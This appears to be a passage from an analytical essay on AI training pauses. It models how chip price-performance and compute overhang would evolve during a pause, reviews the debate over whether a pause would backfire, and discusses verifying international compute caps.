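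Orders could fall more sharply at first, because developers would have idle training chips. The lab in Gan's model uses half of its compute for capability research and 45% for customers. Moving the research half to customers would about double the compute available to serve them. With customer demand doubling every year, the lab could go roughly a year without buying chips for growth, though it would still have to replace worn-out chips. Sales might therefore drop abruptly and then recover while the pause was still in force. Chipmakers that foresaw the recovery would have little reason to cut research.

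Chipmakers depend heavily on the AI market. Fortune (2025) reported that nearly every major chipmaker was centring its strategy on AI. But that includes chips for running AI systems as well as for training them, so the report is much stronger evidence that a collapse of the whole AI market would hurt chipmakers than that a ban on frontier training would.

### Price-performance after five years

The research equation gives a simple formula for a pause. Let g be the growth rate of price-performance when the pause begins, with continuous compounding, and let research effort stay at a share s of its earlier level. With λ at 1,

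growth rate of H = s × g × (H/H_0)^(−β)

This means that (H/H_0)^β rises by the same amount, β × s × g, every year. After t years,

H(t)/H(0) = (1 + β × s × g × t)^(1/β)

If price-performance was growing 1.37-fold a year, g is ln 1.37, or about 0.315. Over a five-year pause, a fixed trend then gives a gain of 1.37^5, or about 4.8-fold. With β at 0.2 and research effort halved, the formula gives (1 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.315 × 5)^5, or about 2.1-fold.

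| Research effort during the pause | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 and a two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 4.8 times | 4.8 times | 4.8 times | 4.8 times |
| Constant | 4.3 times | 3.9 times | 3.4 times | 4.5 times |
| Half its earlier level | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 2.0 times | 2.9 times |
| A tenth of its earlier level | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

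β hardly matters once research has fallen by half, because price-performance doesn't rise enough for diminishing returns to make much difference. The response to research effort, λ, matters more. When λ isn't 1, s^λ replaces s in the formula. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.1, which imply the same long-run returns as the central case, halving research leaves a gain of 2.9 times instead of 2.1. *GATE*'s exponents, without its ceiling, give 3.9 times, compared with 4.4 if research effort stays constant. Work on λ would therefore be more useful than work on β to a modeller studying pauses.

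The gap between the fixed trend and the case with half the research is a factor of 2.3. Training compute has been growing 5-fold a year, so this is worth about six months of growth:

log(4.8/2.1) / log 5 ≈ 0.5 years

Even if price-performance stopped improving, the difference would be slightly less than a year. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 1.49-fold growth a year, price-performance would improve 7.3-fold on the fixed trend and 2.5-fold with half the research, a gap of about eight months. A given gap takes longer to close if compute grows more slowly after the pause. At 2.5-fold growth a year, closing the factor of 2.3 would take 11 months.

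The last column of the table allows for chips that companies have already begun to develop when the pause starts. For the first two years, price-performance stays on its old path and rises 1.9-fold. The formula applies to the remaining three years, when price-performance rises another 1.6-fold if research has halved. This lag makes the overhang at the end of the pause larger, but it also means that new chips still reflect the reduced research for two years after training restarts. By the end of those two years, price-performance is below trend by a factor of 2.3, the same shortfall as at the end of a pause without a lag.

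Halving research for five years is a severe cut. More often, effort might drop to a share s and then start growing again at some rate a. In that case,

H(t)/H(0) = [1 + β × s × g × (e^(a × t) − 1) / a]^(1/β)

If research falls by 18%, the largest fall in the earlier illustration, and then resumes its old growth of about 6% a year, price-performance rises 3.8-fold in five years. If research falls by 7% instead, price-performance rises 4.4-fold. Both results differ from the fixed trend by at most two months of compute growth. A fixed trend is therefore a good approximation for a pause that stops only frontier training, unless chip companies respond far more strongly than they have in the past.

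The choice of model barely matters for short pauses. Over six months, price-performance rises 17% on the fixed trend and 8% if research is halved.

### What makes up an overhang

When a pause ends, developers may have better chips, more chips, better algorithms and more money than when it began. Forecasters who combine these into one number can't tell which of them would change under different hardware assumptions.

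The formula measures the part of the overhang that comes from better chips. Another part comes from the number of chips, which depends on what people bought during the pause and how many factories the industry built. A developer that spent five years buying chips to serve customers could switch many of them to training on the day the pause ended. Weak demand would reduce this part of the overhang as well, since chipmakers with falling orders build fewer factories.

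Better algorithms could be by far the largest part. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, it improves 243-fold in five years. If it grows half as fast on a log scale, it still improves 16-fold. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under various limits on training runs or hardware. It finds that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, although caps at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025 might slow it. A treaty that allowed only approved training methods could have a larger effect. Hardware progress affects this part only indirectly, by making chips cheaper so that researchers can run more experiments.

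The money a developer could save during a pause depends least on the hardware assumption. A developer that set aside a $1 billion training budget each year would have $5 billion to spend after five years. But investors might want the money back, and the developer could spend it only as fast as it could obtain chips.

These parts multiply, so exaggerating each of them can greatly inflate the total. One commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an essay drafted in August 2023, estimated that training runs could grow more than 32,000-fold after a three-year pause. The commenter assumed a factor of 64 from hardware, another 64 from algorithms and 8 from spending. The hardware factor assumes three new chip generations in three years, each four times better than the last. If price-performance instead grows 1.49-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and spending still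 grows eightfold over the pause, the total is about 700-fold.

Gan's takeoff model helps estimate how much extra compute speeds up research. In the model, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The table applies his equations to a five-year pause at the start of takeoff. It assumes that compute resumes doubling every six months after the pause, and that with constant spending, the compute stock grows in line with price-performance.

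| What happens during the pause | Growth in compute | Length of takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock stays constant | None | 18 months |
| Constant spending, half the chip research | 2.1 times | 14 months |
| Constant spending, fixed hardware trend | 4.8 times | 10.5 months |
| Compute keeps doubling every six months | 1,024 times | 1 month |

The choice of hardware model changes the length of takeoff by three or four months. Growth in spending and in the number of chips can shorten takeoff by much more. An analyst worried about overhang should therefore forecast chip purchases during the pause first, and refine the research equation afterward.

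### The argument that a pause would backfire

The argument from overhang is older than proposals to pause AI training. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* considered what would happen if human-level AI had to wait for a difficult breakthrough in software. Sandberg's summary, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains that if hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, so they can't run many copies. If software is the bottleneck, computers keep improving while developers work on the problem, so once they solve it they can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. Late success would therefore bring a more sudden takeoff than early success.

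*Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, making a similar argument. He expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than the AI needed.

Both versions assume that hardware improves whether or not AI does. That was reasonable at the time, when most demand for better processors came from uses other than AI. Sandberg did consider deliberately slowing Moore's Law, but doubted that anyone would want to.

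In the debate over pausing AI, the bottleneck is regulation rather than software. An open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (September 2023), Nora Belrose argued that hardware research would continue under any realistic pause because chips have so many other uses. She assumed price-performance would keep doubling every 2.5 years, which gives a 16-fold gain in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve so suddenly that researchers would have little time to find and correct dangerous behaviour. Ending the pause gradually would help, but she doubted governments would manage it well.

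Belrose bases her figures on a fixed trend. If chip research stopped growing when the pause began, her 16-fold gain would shrink to about 9-fold under the research equation with β at 0.2. If research fell by half, the gain would be 3.4-fold. But she expects some countries to stay out of the pause and keep developing AI. Their chip purchases would make a large fall in research less likely, so her assumption of steady progress fits that kind of pause better than a worldwide one.

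*Against "argument from overhang risk"* replies that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that advances AI. Companies would invest less in chip research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Developers would also need time to use up whatever overhang remained. If using it up took as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause, the pause would not reduce the time available to study increasingly powerful systems.

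Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, considers two simple outcomes after a pause. Developers might catch up with the path they would have followed, or progress might resume at its old rate from where it stopped. He expects something in between. A developer will probably do a 10^28 FLOP training run better if it learned from a 10^27 FLOP run a year earlier. AI progress also attracts revenue, investment and staff, and a pause would reduce all three. These effects make full catch-up less likely even if chips improve on schedule.

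Historical evidence gives the sceptics some support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress for an outside interruption followed by rapid catch-up. The closest match was the land speed record, which hardly improved between 1939 and 1963. Car builders then started using jet engines developed for aircraft, and the record rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach its old trend.

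That case fits the demand argument well. Record-breaking cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts did not slow the engines' development. AI, by contrast, is a major market for graphics processors and the only one for Google's TPUs, so a long worldwide halt to AI would reduce the incentive to improve those chips. A narrower pause might leave most of that incentive in place.

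The lack of better examples is only modest evidence against overhang, because governments rarely halt a technology completely, let its main input keep improving and then remove every restriction. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that temporary bans often last longer than planned or leave permanent rules behind, so developers may never get to use the whole overhang. One reader of AI Impacts objected that AI may differ from other technologies because compute is its bottleneck and will keep getting cheaper with or without a pause.

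Commenters on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argued that demand for chips would continue during a pause because customers would go on using existing AI systems, gamers would still buy graphics processors, and robots might create new demand even without further AI progress. They added that existing commitments would delay any cut in chip research by several years. The argument is strong for a short pause in frontier training and is consistent with the small effects calculated above. It is much weaker for a decade-long pause on all large training, because customers may eventually lose interest in AI systems that no longer improve.

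Fast catch-up isn't harmful in every model. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* compares the risk that accumulates each month a model of a given capability is in use with the risk of moving to a more capable one. Suppose a lab pauses for a year at the start of takeoff and learns nothing useful about safety. Compute quadruples during the pause, so the lab later passes through the dangerous levels of capability faster. The takeoff ends about five months late instead of twelve, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points.

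This benefit comes entirely from the growth of compute during the pause. Without that growth, waiting would only prolong exposure to the existing model. The result also requires the danger of advancing to depend only on how far capability rises, not how fast. Gan acknowledges that if faster advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up could raise the overall risk. In his example, a one-year pause raises risk if it starts later than about month 13.

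### When trained AI systems keep working on chips

AI systems that developers have already trained can keep running during a pause in training. If those systems help design chips, research effort may keep growing even while human research shrinks.

In Davidson's simple equation for chip research, AI raises research effort at 0.7 × f times the growth rate of the compute that runs it, where f is the share of tasks that AI does. During a pause, f might stay roughly constant because nobody trains a more capable system, but the compute can still grow. If it doubles every year, which is 69% growth with continuous compounding, AI that does 20% of the tasks raises research effort by about 10% a year, and AI that does half of them raises it by 24%.

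The table uses these rates for a in the formula above, with β = 0.2. Human research and equipment stay constant after any initial cut.

| Share of chip research that AI does | Price-performance after five years, no initial cut | After an initial cut of one half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 5.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 50% | 11 times | 3.8 times |

With no initial cut, an automation share of 20% is enough to push price-performance above the fixed trend's 4.8 times, so an endogenous model can imply a larger hardware overhang than a fixed trend. Idle training chips could add a little more. If they doubled the compute available to AI chip researchers, research effort would rise by about 10% at an automation share of 20%, and by 27% at 50%.

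The simple equation leaves out bottlenecks, so it probably overstates these gains. Simulated designs still need physical tests, and a company that has lost customers may close the labs that run them. It may also be inconsistent to assume that a pause halves human research while the compute for AI researchers doubles every year, since both depend partly on demand for chips.

On the other hand, f could rise during the pause, because chip companies might find new ways to use existing AI systems, connect them to better design tools or give them more time to work on each problem. A modeller should hold the AI systems' capability fixed once training stops, but let their use in chip research keep spreading.

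Without a pause, more capable AI would take over a growing share of chip research, and price-performance might rise much more than 5-fold in five years. A pause can therefore slow hardware progress relative to a world without one and still leave a larger overhang than a fixed trend does. Modelers should report both the effect on chip progress and the size of the overhang.

### What the pauses of 2026 can show

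Some AI developers paused part of their own training in 2026. These pauses show that a company can interrupt training while the wider chip market continues, but they were far too small to show how chip research responds to lower demand.

Suppose a one-month pause somehow halved chip research across the entire industry for that month. Even with no delay between research and products, price-performance would end the month at most about 1.3% below its trend. Chip prices and generations change far too unevenly for anyone to detect a gap that small.

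Sales figures don't resolve the question either. Broadcom's TPU shipments jumped in the third quarter of 2026, which fits the view that demand from customers and other developers can outweigh an interruption at one company. But buyers order chips well before they receive them, so shipments in a given quarter mostly reflect earlier plans. Sales were also growing quickly for other reasons, and nobody knows how much faster they would have grown without the pauses.

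Data on new orders would be more informative, especially if it compared developers that paused with similar ones that did not. Cancelled orders at the companies that paused would support the link between training and chip demand, while if those companies used their chips to serve customers and kept buying more, that would support the view that other uses sustain the market. Showing any effect on price-performance would still require a pause long enough to change chipmakers' research budgets, and several more years for the resulting chips to appear.

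### Enforcing a cap while compute gets cheaper

A fixed limit on training compute becomes harder to enforce as chips improve. Suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^26 FLOP. Chips sold at the end of 2025 provide roughly 4.6 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over their lifetime, so a run just over the limit uses about $22 million worth of chip life. After five years, that cost falls to $4.5 million on the fixed trend, or to $10.5 million with half the chip research. More organisations can afford a forbidden run in either case, but their number grows faster on the fixed trend.

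The number of chips matters as well as their cost. Completing 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 23,000 H100s running at half their peak speed. If all the improvement in price-performance came from faster chips, five years on the fixed trend would reduce that to about 4,800 chips, and the case with half the research would reduce it to about 11,000. If chips became cheaper but no faster, a violator would still need about 23,000. Inspectors therefore can't work out how small a data centre they need to watch from a price-performance forecast alone.

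Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute. They warn that developers could connect several sites of that size for one large training run. In the fixed-trend case, one such site could exceed the limit by itself by the end of the pause.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through their narrow supply chain, because secret data centres may be hard to find. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras, and data centres could keep records showing that they have too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden training run. Another method would limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, so that the chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently take part in distributed training. Most of the methods they review, they say, still need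 years of development.

Inspectors already have little margin for error. If they had lost track of 1% of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026, the missing chips could have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, six times the limit in this example. The same percentage error becomes more dangerous as the compute stock grows. Stein-Perlman notes that monitoring methods may also improve, so enforcement doesn't have to get harder if they improve faster than the task grows.

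Better algorithms create a separate problem, because they let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Pilz and colleagues report that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. To keep the same abilities out of reach, governments would have to lower the limit repeatedly and inspect many more training runs. Large developers normally use cheaper computation to move further ahead too, but if a cap stops them, smaller developers can close the gap.

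In Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, growing compute sets a deadline for cooperation. A leading country and a follower six months behind both pause, but either could secretly resume development. The follower would initially need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level, but compute doubles every six months, so by month 24 it would need only 5.7 months. A shorter catch-up time leaves countries less time to respond to cheating, so they need more monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens at month 19 of the pause.

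Compute grows about 9-fold in those 19 months. If it grew more slowly, the agreement could last longer. A five-year pause such as Plan A's would stay within roughly the same limit if compute grew no more than about 1.55-fold a year. The fixed trend in price-performance would by itself multiply compute 4.8-fold over the whole pause, so spending on chips could grow only 1.8-fold. If chip research were halved, spending could grow 4.3-fold. Halving the cost of monitoring would raise the limit on compute growth from 9-fold to about 39-fold. All these figures depend on the costs and benefits that Gan assumes for each country.

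Governments could also restrict chip sales. That would limit the number of chips and, after a delay, slow improvements in their price-performance, but it would leave less compute for customers of existing AI systems. A pause that protects those customers is probably easier to agree on, but their demand would keep the compute stock growing and make the agreement harder to enforce.
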